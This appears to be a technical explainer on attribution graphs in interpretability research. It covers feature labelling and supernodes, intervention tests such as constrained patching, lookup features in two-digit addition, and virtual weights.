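| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 82 nodes and increases completeness by 0.13. Raising it further to 0.95 adds another 99 nodes but increases completeness by only 0.04. The default graph is small enough to read, but it leaves 30% of the weighted input unexplained. If a path begins abruptly at some feature, the threshold may have excluded earlier nodes, which a reader can check by raising it.

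Besides pruning, researchers can get smaller graphs by training transcoders with fewer active features. Lindsey and colleagues found that combining the two methods works best. On GPT-2, relying entirely on sparse transcoders or too heavily on pruning gave worse replacement scores for a given graph size. They recommend training transcoders with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have.

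### Labelling and grouping features

Pruned graphs often still contain hundreds of nodes, and each feature is at first identified only by an index number. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it, the output tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, and its neighbours in the graph.

Features near the model's input and output are the easiest to label. Input features, which are common in early layers, respond to a particular word or a few related ones. Output features, common in late layers, promote particular tokens, and their labels start with "say". For example, a "say DA_" feature promotes three-letter tokens that start with DA. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract, and more of their labels depend on judgement.

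Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable. Human labels can also be wrong, as they discovered when they checked some of their arithmetic features against every possible input.

Labels also tend to be broader than the features they describe. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, and the features became narrower as the transcoder grew. Lindsey and colleagues describe something similar for spelling. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. It isn't clear whether the model works this way or the transcoder has split one feature into several.

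Several narrow features often have the same role, so researchers group them into supernodes. In the acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so they form one supernode. The "say D_" supernode has six features, and "say _A" has one.

Members of a supernode should generally promote each other and affect later nodes in the same direction. To calculate the edge between two supernodes, Ameisen and colleagues add up the edges from the source group into each member of the target group, then average these sums, giving more weight to members that get more of their input from outside their own group. Suppose the target group has two members. One gets all its input from outside the group, and its edges from the source group add up to 0.6. The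 other gets half its input from outside, and its edges add up to 0.3. The edge between the groups is then (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.5.

### From three words to "DAG"

The graph is easiest to read backwards from the output. The model's vocabulary has a separate marker for capital letters, and "dag" is a single token, so the model has to produce all three letters at once.

The strongest evidence for how the model completes the acronym is three paths in the graph, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features at the last position that represent the word's first letter and its place in the acronym. For example, "Digital" leads to "say D_" and "Analytics" to "say _A". These letter features have positive edges to a "say DAG" feature and to the "DAG" logit.

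Some features combine letters from different words. The "say DA_" feature depends on both "Digital" and "Analytics", and it weakened when Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either one. Most of the effect of "Analytics" passes through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", all in layer 13 or later, so the model seems to assemble the acronym in the last third of its layers.

The word features come before the letter features in the prompt, so the edges between them must run through attention heads. The OV parts of these heads carry information about each word to the last position, where MLPs amplify it into a letter. Each word also has a direct edge to the "DAG" logit, along which attention heads carry information that already favours the answer, without a later MLP.

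Two more groups of features supply context. One is active inside acronyms and the other after an N at the start of an acronym. Both have positive edges to the logit, which makes sense because the model needs to represent that an acronym is due and that its first letter is already there.

In the graph, "National" has almost no influence on the output. Its letter is already in the prompt, but the model still has to take the next letter from "Digital" rather than "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" helps determine which tokens the attention heads attend to. The graph can't confirm this because it holds attention patterns fixed, so the lack of strong edges from "National" is not evidence that the word is irrelevant.

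### What the connections mean

The same few kinds of connection occur in most graphs:

| Connection | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive edge | The source raised the target's preactivation or logit on this prompt | "Digital" to "say D_" |
| Negative edge | The source lowered it, although other inputs may have outweighed the reduction | Layer-1 error at position 1 to G |
| Direct edge to the output | The source affected the logit through residual connections and attention heads, without another feature in between | "Analytics" to "DAG" |
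| Chain of edges | The source acted through other features | "Analytics" to "say _A" to "say DA_" to "DAG" |
| No edge | There was no direct effect, or pruning removed it | F to the logit |

The sign of a chain is the product of the signs of its edges. A feature therefore supports the answer if it suppresses a second feature that suppresses the answer. When a source reaches the output by several chains with different signs, the reader has to weigh them against each other. Influence can't be used for this because it is calculated as if every chain were positive.

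The standard graph includes only active features, so a negative edge into a feature never means that the source switched it off. If a feature has a large negative input, its positive inputs were strong enough to keep it active.

Positive edges to the output can also be misread. A feature that is active inside acronyms may raise the logits of many three-letter tokens, which would help explain why the model produced an acronym but not why it chose "DAG" over another one. Comparing the feature's edges to several logit nodes can show whether it raises "DAG" in particular or three-letter tokens in general.

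### Is the grouping only in the reader's eye?

Two careful readers could group the same features differently, and their diagrams might suggest different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping is somewhat subjective. They tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors and by their edges, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They also didn't measure how coherent their supernodes were, or how much of the output their simplified diagrams explained. They deliberately left out features that were necessary but unsurprising, such as those that recognise a maths problem.

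Manual reading is slow as well. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced reader. Their alternative is to test each feature on new prompts and group features by fixed rules. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model writes four or five short probe prompts about the concepts involved, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The software then records where each feature is most active and applies these rules in order:

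1. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes is a detector for that word.
2. A feature from layer 7 or later that reliably peaks on function words such as "is" or "the" is an output feature. It takes its name from the nearest content word that it seems to promote.
3. A feature whose activity is spread over many words represents a relationship.
4. Nearly all the remaining features represent a concept expressed by several related words.

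Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Checking a feature on the probes can correct a mistaken first impression of its role. One feature in Gemma-2 2B peaked on "is" in the original prompt and looked like a detector for that word. On the probes it also peaked on "the" and "as", usually just before "capital", and it received the label "Say (capital)" under the rules.

On the Dallas graph, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A published human grouping of a graph for the same prompt used only 21 features and scored 0.70 and 0.30. The scores depend on which features are included and hardly at all on how they are grouped, so the higher scores don't mean that the automatic groups were better.

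Birardi and Paulo therefore also tried to change the model's answer with the supernodes. To turn Indianapolis into Saint Paul, for example, they suppressed the features labelled as belonging to Indiana and amplified those for Minnesota, while letting the model recalculate its attention. The control was a random set of features from outside all the supernodes, with the same number in each layer. The model gave the intended answer in these shares of cases:

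| Type of fact | Pairs tested | Labelled supernodes | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labelled features clearly carry relevant information, since choosing features by influence alone worked far less well, with a success rate of 4.2% for state capitals. The headline figures are generous, though, because they count the best of seven combinations of supernodes for each pair, with a search for the right strength where the default failed. Using the city, state and capital supernodes together at the default strength changed only about 31% of the capitals.

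The experiment is a weaker test of the grouping itself, because the random features came from outside every supernode. It is better evidence that the pipeline selected the right features than that it drew the right boundaries between them. The results for single groups give some support for the boundaries. Swapping only the city features worked in 8.3% of pairs, compared with 24.1% for the state features and 19.8% for the capital features. Human and automatic groups for Dallas performed about equally in a direct comparison. The human groups redirected the answer to Austin from 38 of 49 other states, and the automatic groups did so from 40.

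The rules still depend on human judgement. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on trial graphs and didn't test how sensitive the results are to those thresholds. The method also failed on a French prompt until they added French function words. But the judgement is now set out in a list of thresholds that other researchers can inspect and alter.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, take a different approach and group units by what they do in the graph. Their graphs consist of MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, but the procedure would also work with transcoder features. For each neuron they calculate how much each prompt token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the leading output tokens. They then compare neurons on both counts and combine the two similarities with a harmonic mean:

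similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the similarity of the inputs and b is the similarity of the outputs, with negative values set to zero. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the result is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions get a similarity of zero. This favors supernodes whose members act in the same direction, which prevents some of the cancellation that grouping could otherwise hide.

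It works well by that standard. On prompts about state capitals, at most 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% for three standard clustering methods. But the clusters were not sharply separated. On a scale from −1 to 1, their separation score was 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64, and the researchers chose the numbers of clusters by hand. The low scores suggest that many neurons could reasonably belong to more than one cluster, which would also explain why human readers disagree.

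The second half of the pipeline labels the clusters. One language model describes a cluster, and another uses only this description to predict the cluster's inputs or its effects on the output. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values. On eight supernodes assembled by hand, descriptions of the inputs scored 0.77 on average, about the same as an expert's 0.78. Descriptions of the output effects scored 0.81, compared with the expert's 0.65. The comparison gives the language model an advantage, because Arora and colleagues used the best of its 20 attempts for each label.

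They also switched off the finished clusters one at a time. The model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the cluster labelled "capital city first token", its top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Without "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Both effects fit the labels. However, the "Dallas Texas" cluster seems to merge the city with the state, which human readers had put in separate supernodes. This is the most important distinction for finding out whether the model first works out the state and then its capital.

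## Checking a graph by intervention: Michael Jordan and basketball

The research model that completed the acronym also completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", with 65% probability. The graph that Ameisen and colleagues drew for this prompt has two main paths. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and leads to features for sports in general, which raise the logits of "basketball", "football" and other sports. The other starts at features for Michael Jordan and leads to features for basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". The words "plays" and "sport" therefore narrow the answer to a sport, and the name determines which one. Features on both paths also connect to the logit through direct edges that run only through attention heads.

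These paths describe the local replacement model. Its output matches the original model's on this prompt, but that is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement model works like the original. To test it, researchers change features inside the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph implies.

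If the two paths run in parallel, suppressing the start of one should make "basketball" less likely but leave the other path mostly intact. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a comparatively small effect on the other supernode. In a single chain, suppressing the earlier supernode would also have weakened the later one. Suppressing the "basketball discussion" features, which lie between Jordan and the answer, also had a large effect on the logit.

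The experiment doesn't isolate the model's knowledge of Jordan very cleanly. The "Michael Jordan" supernode combines features for the word "Michael", a layer-1 feature for the full name, features for other celebrities and some polysemantic features, one of which responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Jordan's name. The result is evidence for a separate route through the group as a whole, but it doesn't show what each feature contributes.

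### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

Suppressing a feature is simple if it writes to only one layer. A cross-layer feature writes to many, and subtracting its decoder vector from the stream at every layer while the model runs can count the feature's effect twice.

Suppose a feature writes 1 unit to layer 1's output and 1 unit to layer 2's, so it contributes 2 units to the residual stream. In the original model, layer 2's MLP produces its unit by copying the one from layer 1. To remove the feature, a researcher subtracts 1 unit after layer 1. Layer 2's MLP then has nothing to copy and writes 0. The researcher still subtracts the feature's second unit, which leaves the stream at −1, so the intervention has removed 3 units instead of 2. The excess can become large over more layers.

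Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the feature's activation a.
2. Choose a range of layers and a steering factor M, the number by which to multiply the activation.
3. For each layer ℓ in the range, calculate a new MLP output from the recorded output y(ℓ) and the feature's decoder vector d(ℓ):

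   y′(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (M − 1) a d(ℓ)

4. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range held at these new values and the attention patterns held at the recorded ones.
5. After the range, let the MLPs respond as usual, and measure the later features and the logits.

A factor of 0 ablates the feature. A factor of −1 flips the sign of its activation, which changes the stream twice as much as ablation. For a supernode, researchers add up the changes for all its features. In the example, a factor of 0 sets both MLP outputs to 1 − 1 = 0, so the stream loses 2 units.

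If the feature is in layer 1 and the range ends at layer 5, the intervention can change the activation of a feature in layer 3, but holding the MLP outputs fixed removes some or all of the effects of that change. A longer range includes more of what the original feature writes, but leaves fewer layers whose MLP outputs can change in response. If the range reached the last layer, every MLP output would be fixed in advance, and the experiment would not test how the model responds.

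Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range, so that each can respond to the changes before it, and then passes the resulting residual stream back to the original model. This captures the effects that constrained patching blocks, but repeatedly encoding and decoding features can cause errors to build up. Ameisen and colleagues consider iterative patching less suitable for testing a graph because the perturbation is less precise. The method is also partly circular, since inside the range the transcoder calculates the response that the experiment is supposed to check.

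### Which results test the graph

As the worked network showed, an experiment with frozen attention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge. Suppose a graph contains a chain in which feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the logit of a token X. Suppressing A lowers B's activation more or less automatically, and the drop is guaranteed if the intervention's range of layers ends at the layer where B reads the residual stream.

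The effect on C is not guaranteed, because the original model's MLPs consist of neurons and don't contain B. They receive a changed stream, and C falls only if they respond to it roughly as the transcoder would. If the transcoder describes them wrongly, C may hardly change or even rise. The effects on C and on the token X are therefore the ones that test the graph.

By this standard, a fall in the basketball features after suppressing the "Michael Jordan" supernode would be weak evidence. The effect on the logit is better evidence, but part of it was also expected, because the Jordan features have a direct edge to the logit. The small effect on the "sport" supernode is informative because the graph has no strong path between it and the Jordan features, and the original MLPs, which could still respond to the change after the patched range, didn't provide one.

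### How strongly to steer, and in which layers

For the acronym "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the supernodes with a factor of −1. Suppressing the features for each word weakened the letter features that depend on it, which matches the graph. But suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" had only a minor effect on the "DAG" logit, although both lie on the path to it. Suppressing "say _A" had more than a minor effect only when they changed the factor to −5.

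Ameisen and colleagues give two reasons. The "say _A" supernode has one feature, whereas "say D_" has six, and "say _A" affects the logit indirectly, through "say DA_". Both reasons are plausible, and a reader can check them against the edge weights. There may also be redundancy, since several paths support "DAG" and the others may be enough when one weakens. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a mechanism can be important without being strictly necessary for the output.

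Still, a factor of −5 changes the stream six times as much as removing the feature would. It also gives the feature a negative activation, which no text can produce. An effect at this strength shows that the feature's direction can influence the output, but not how much the feature contributed at its original activation.

Other prompts also need strong steering. Ameisen and colleagues often have to use negative multiples to change an output meaningfully, and when they add a feature that was inactive, they often give it an activation well above its typical level. They suspect that the features do play the expected roles and that the interventions capture the mechanisms only partly. Constrained patching supports this somewhat, because it leaves out whatever the feature writes after the patched range of layers. But researchers could give the same explanation if the graph had overstated the feature's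 role. If they treat a weak effect as a sign of an incomplete intervention, and a strong effect after more steering as confirmation of the graph, almost no result can count against it. Suppressing unrelated features at the same strength and in the same layers would help to distinguish an incomplete intervention from an overstated role.

The choice of layers poses a similar problem. For each supernode in the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues used the end layer that suppressed the logit most. Constrained patching requires a range of layers, and one that ends too early would miss much of the features' output. But the largest effect among many ranges overstates the typical one. This bias matters most for the logit results, because the end layers were chosen by their effect on the logit.

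The layer-range experiment on the "Analytics" features is more convincing. These features act on the logit mostly through letter features in layer 13 and later. If the range starts at layer 1, the effect of suppressing "Analytics" should level off before the end of the range reaches layer 13. It should then shrink as the range extends further, because constrained patching increasingly prevents the letter features from passing the change on. The graph thus implies a particular curve, which is harder to match by chance than a single large effect. However, the experiment again used a large steering factor.

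### Testing many features at once

A few case studies can't show how often graphs would pass such tests. The ablations on 20 prompts provide broader evidence. In them, influence predicted effects on the output better than direct edges or activation did. Ameisen and colleagues ran these ablations using constrained patching over various layer ranges. They measured each effect with KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and correlated its logarithm with the logarithm of each predictor.

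The most useful part of this result is that influence does better than direct edges, because this suggests that the chains of features in a graph correspond at least partly to something in the original model.

To test pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each source feature over three layers, starting with the one where it reads the residual stream, and recorded the relative change in the activation of later features. The correlation of 0.72 between this change and influence is a Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. A value of 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly, even if their sizes were wrong. In scatter plots for three prompts, relatively few pairs had large influence but no ablation effect, or little influence but a large effect.

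Using the same three-layer rule for every feature avoids picking the best range for each one, though Ameisen and colleagues call their choice arbitrary. The bigger limitation is that the correlation covers all pairs of features, including those with direct edges. Ablation is nearly certain to confirm direct edges, so including them probably raises the correlation. A separate correlation for pairs that interact only through other features would better test whether the original model follows the chains in the graph.

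### Perturbing the replacement and the original

A more demanding test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compare the effects in each later layer. Ameisen and colleagues did this at single token positions, with attention frozen in both models. They either added a feature's encoder vector or a random direction to the residual stream, or changed an earlier feature. They consider changes to earlier features the most realistic, because the model may barely use a random direction, and the replacement model is most sensitive to encoder vectors.

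For each model, they subtracted the normal activations from the perturbed ones to get the net change at every later layer. One layer after the intervention, the two models' changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. If the error is relative to the squared length of the original model's change, predicting no change would give an error of 1.

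A short calculation shows what the two figures imply together. Let c be the cosine and r the length of the replacement's change divided by the length of the original's:

error = 1 + r² − 2rc

With c = 0.8 and r = 1, the error is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. The reported averages are therefore what we would expect if the replacement got the size of the change about right and its direction somewhat wrong. If the replacement's change were twice as long as the original's and the cosine stayed the same, the error would be 1 + 4 − 3.2 = 1.8, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting no change.

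The discrepancy compounds over further layers. The directions drift apart gradually, while Ameisen and colleagues say the sizes can go catastrophically wrong. Larger transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs better, but they do worse on size and show signs of being slightly worse on direction, so accurate reconstruction on ordinary text evidently doesn't guarantee the right response to a change. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines and a lower error one layer later, but in the largest ones the errors then built up slightly faster. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the shorter paths in cross-layer transcoders may help here.

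They suspect that the errors in size come from the frozen normalisation denominators. In the original model, recalculated denominators can dampen a change, as they did when feature F was doubled in the worked network. This would explain why size is less accurate than direction, but not why larger transcoders do worse, since the denominators are frozen regardless of transcoder size. The constant error vectors, which can't respond to the change, are probably another cause.

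The case studies can succeed despite these results because they use a much weaker test. They usually change a whole supernode, often using the layer range with the largest effect, and check whether other supernodes and the output move in the expected direction. A replacement model can pass that test and still be wrong about how much an individual feature will change ten layers later. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level. A tested link between two nearby supernodes is more trustworthy than the exact weights along a long chain.

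### Tests on open models

Other researchers have since run interventions on models that anyone can download. Hanna and Mueller found features in Llama-3.2 1B that help it interpret fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause. Lindsey and colleagues report that intervening on these features changed how the model continued the fragment.

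Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, used stricter controls. They studied three tasks that language models perform when they manage a store of remembered facts, and identified the ten features that recurred most often in the graphs for each task. They then ablated these features on prompts they had set aside for testing. For comparison, they ablated random features that were active in the same layers and at the same token position. The table gives the gap between the two ablations in their average effect on the probability of the model's preferred token:

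| Model | Extracting a fact | Deciding whether to add, change or delete one | Answering from stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

In most cases, the features from the graphs clearly mattered more than random ones. For extraction and answering in the smallest model, however, the gap was indistinguishable from zero, even though the replacement model chose the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. So the most recurrent features may have little causal effect even when the two models' outputs match. The effect may instead be spread over many features. In the 8B model, ablating 100 features instead of ten raised the gap for extraction from 0.224 to 0.358. Mao and colleagues' comparison is good evidence about which features matter, but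 it doesn't test the edges between them.

Edges can predict the effects of an intervention badly, and one reason is that features switch on or off during it. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured this with SAEs on two small Pythia models. These SAEs keep only the 16 or 32 features with the highest scores at each position. Ablating one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. A standard graph keeps the original selection, so it misses every feature that enters or leaves it. For one pair of layers, the typical error in the predicted change was 74% of the size of the true change. Repeating the selection with the predicted scores reduced the error to 12%.

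Li's results are also a reason to be cautious about strong steering. Multiplying a feature's activation by 0.9 changed which features were selected in 19% to 25% of cases, while multiplying it by 4 did so in 95% to 99%. Transcoders with JumpReLU may be less affected because the number of active features isn't fixed, but a feature's activation still jumps when it crosses the threshold. With ReLU, which has no jump, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the squared change.

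Although Li's corrected graph predicted the features better than the standard graph, it predicted changes in the original model's output less accurately on a test of subject–verb agreement. The features that entered or left the selection implied a larger change than the model had made. Some of this switching therefore comes from the SAE, and a graph that predicts it more accurately doesn't necessarily describe the model better.

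*Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports a different kind of intervention, in which the researchers edited a fact in the model's weights and kept the transcoder from the unedited model. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about related facts that the edit shouldn't have affected. The researchers conclude that error nodes absorbed the part of the computation the old transcoder could no longer represent. It is reassuring that the stricter replacement score revealed the mismatch, but further training of the transcoder on general text from the edited model didn't restore the score.

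Mazur and colleagues tested their graphs of an image-generation model, FLUX.1 [schnell]. They ablated single features in the original model and compared the effects with the features' influence in the graphs. They describe the agreement as comparable to that in Ameisen and colleagues' test, but the two tests had different designs, and Mazur and colleagues took all 86 target features from their own case studies.

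Few of these experiments show what happens when attention is free to change. Birardi and Paulo's swaps of state capitals come closest. The swaps worked even though the model recalculated its attention, but without a matching run with frozen attention, the experiment can't show how much of the effect passes through changes in attention.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) does include such a comparison. The researchers added steering vectors to the stream to change whether models refuse a request. Freezing all attention scores reduced the vectors' performance by only about 8.75% across two model families. This suggests that frozen attention can be a good approximation, at least for steering refusals. Steering vectors aren't transcoder features, though, and attention may matter much more for other behaviours. Testing that with graphs requires graphs that include the causes of attention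 patterns, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) set out to provide in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

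## Adding 36 and 59: one prompt and the general rule

Two-digit addition is a good case for testing how much of one graph holds beyond its own prompt, because there are only 10,000 possible problems and researchers can run a model on all of them. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95", then checked the features in the graph against every other sum. Haiku adds well without the prefix "calc:", but the 18-layer research model needs it, and using the same prompt for both makes them comparable.

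### Operand plots

An operand plot shows how active one feature is at the "=" token on every problem from 0+0 to 99+99. It is a grid of 100 by 100 squares, with the first number along one axis and the second along the other. The pattern in the grid shows what the feature responds to:

| Pattern | What the feature responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One band parallel to an axis | The size of one operand | An operand near 57 |
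| Evenly spaced lines parallel to an axis | The last digit of one operand | An operand ending in 9 |
| A diagonal band | The size of the sum | A sum near 92 |
| Evenly spaced diagonals | The last digit of the sum | A sum ending in 5 |
| A grid of separate points | The last digits of both operands | 6 in one and 9 in the other |

Unlike a sample of example texts, an operand plot covers every case of two-digit addition, so it describes the feature completely within that task. The idea comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), in which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues drew such plots for neurons.

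### From 36 and 59 to 95

In this graph's labels, "_" stands for any digit and "~" means "approximately", so "_6" is a number ending in 6 and "~36" is a number near 36. Input features represent each operand's last digit, its value and its approximate size. Three paths lead from these features to the answer.

The ones-digit path starts from features for "_6" and "_9". These activate a lookup feature for that pair of last digits, "_6 + _9", which activates features for "sum = _5". The low-precision path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a lookup feature for "~36 + ~60", which feeds one for "sum ~92". A third path, of moderate precision, helps narrow the estimate.

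The paths combine in features for "sum = _95" and in the output. Suppose the two magnitude paths narrow the sum to between 88 and 97. The only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95. The model also doesn't need to carry a 1, because the magnitude paths' estimate of about 92 puts the answer in the nineties.

Haiku describes its method differently. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked how it had reached 95, Haiku answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their graph for the conversation contained the same set of addition features as the graph for the short prompt. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text and learned to add by a separate process.

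### Why the graph needs lookup features

A feature for a sum can't take its input directly from features for the two operands. To see why, let h(a, b) be the feature's preactivation on the problem a + b. If each operand makes its own separate contribution, then

h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

where c is a constant. For any numbers x, y, z and w, it follows that

h(x, y) + h(z, w) = h(x, w) + h(z, y)

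because both sides equal u(x) + u(z) + v(y) + v(w) + 2c. If both preactivations on the left exceed the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

For instance, a feature for "sum = 5" should be active on 1+4 and 2+3. The constraint then forces it to be active on 1+3 or 2+4 as well, which add up to 4 and 6, so no feature can detect the sum in one step.

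A feature for a single pair of digits doesn't have this problem. Suppose a first operand ending in 6 contributes 1, a second operand ending in 9 contributes 1, and the threshold is 1.5. The feature is then active only when both conditions hold. A later feature for "sum = _5" can add up the outputs of the lookup features for 6+9, 7+8 and the other pairs whose sum ends in 5. Any one of these is enough to activate it.

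The constraint applies to the model's neurons as well as to transcoder features, since both compute a nonlinear function of a sum of inputs. But the derivation assumes that one operand's contribution doesn't depend on the other operand. Attention patterns and normalisation denominators can differ between problems, so the real model can deviate somewhat from the constraint.

### What happened when researchers suppressed the digits

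Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by flipping the sign of each group of features in Haiku. Suppressing "_6" or "_9" weakened the whole ones-digit path, including "sum = _5" and "sum = _95", but left the magnitude features mostly intact. Suppressing the low-precision features "~30" and "~59" weakened the magnitude features and left the ones-digit path unchanged.

With "_6" suppressed, Haiku answered 98 with high confidence. It seems to have added 9 to itself to get the final 8, while the magnitude paths kept the answer in the nineties. By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should give 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such explanations.

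Both answers support the claim that separate paths handle the size of the sum and its last digit, but they don't show exactly how the last digit changes. If Haiku had only lost the information about one last digit, we would expect it to spread its probability over several numbers in the nineties. The confident 98 may partly reflect the strength of the intervention, which goes beyond removing "_6" and pushes the residual stream away from it.

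Suppressing the "_6 + _9" lookup features spread the answer over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing "sum = _95" spread it over a wider range, perhaps because the "sum ~92" features were still active. These ranges fit the graph better than the individual digits do.

### The same lookup feature in other texts

The graph and interventions show that the "_6 + _9" feature helped to produce 95 on this one prompt. The claim that Haiku adds using lookup features is broader, because it covers every sum. One way to test it is to see what the feature does on other prompts.

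Lindsey and colleagues found the "_6 + _9" feature active in texts that contain no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period had begun at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. It was also active in journal citations. One citation was to volume 36 of *Polymer*, published in 1995, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this citation contained five features also seen in the simple sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 or in a year ending in 0.

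When the researchers replaced "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9" in the citation, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence for the lookup feature than the 98 in the original problem, because a sum with the new pair of digits should end in 8, as Haiku's prediction did.

The feature's role can still vary with the context. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph for this prompt, features for "4 + 5" raise the output "9" directly, but they also feed features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Other features that represent the type of expression favour the second route. A graph for "4 + 5 =" alone would give no reason to expect the second route.

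### Weights that stay the same on every prompt

Another way to look for a general mechanism is to examine the fixed connections between features. The virtual weight between a source feature s and a target t is the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers before the target, dotted with the target's encoder vector:

V(s→t) = [sum over layers ℓ, from s's layer up to the one before t's, of d_s(ℓ)] · e_t

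Training fixes these vectors, so V is the same on every prompt. For features at the same token position, an edge in an attribution graph is

A(s→t) = a_s × V(s→t) + contribution through attention heads

The first term is the part that travels directly along the residual stream. Dunefsky and colleagues had already made this division for per-layer transcoders, where the activation shows how much a fixed connection matters on a given input. The formula omits the normalisation denominator, which also scales the edge and varies between prompts.

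In the worked network from earlier, feature F had the decoder vector (1, 0, 0) and feature G had the encoder vector (0, 3, 0). Their virtual weight is zero, yet the edge between them was 1.5 because all of F's contribution travelled through an attention head. Researchers can calculate weights through attention heads similarly, by including the OV matrices, but the attention pattern on each prompt determines how much such a weight contributes.

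### Connections that are never used

Most virtual weights are hard to interpret, even where attention plays no part. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer coordinates, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular. Almost every pair therefore has some weight between them, as with the three concepts that shared two neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes this interference as the drawback of superposition.

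Interference between two features has no effect if they never occur together. Even if the weight between them is large, the source contributes nothing when its activation is zero, and changing the target's preactivation doesn't matter if the target stays inactive. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in the research model, many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

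They also examined the weights of 1,000 features from their addition graphs over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because some of these connections may matter on rare texts that the sample missed.

Attribution graphs largely avoid the problem because they include only features that are active on the prompt. Three Anthropic researchers, Olah, Turner and Conerly, write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) that this was their main reason for studying such graphs. However, each graph describes only one prompt. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* returns to the more ambitious aim of reading a network's weights like a computer program, and treats superposition as the main obstacle.

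### Weighting connections by how often they are used

Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by measuring which features are active together. Their first measure, expected residual attribution (ERA), averages the source's contribution over a large sample of text, counting only tokens where the target is active:

ERA(s→t) = E[1(a_t > 0) × a_s] × V(s→t)

Here E is the average over tokens, and 1(a_t > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Weakly active features are often polysemantic, so a second measure gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. This is target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

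TWERA(s→t) = (E[a_t × a_s] / E[a_t]) × V(s→t)

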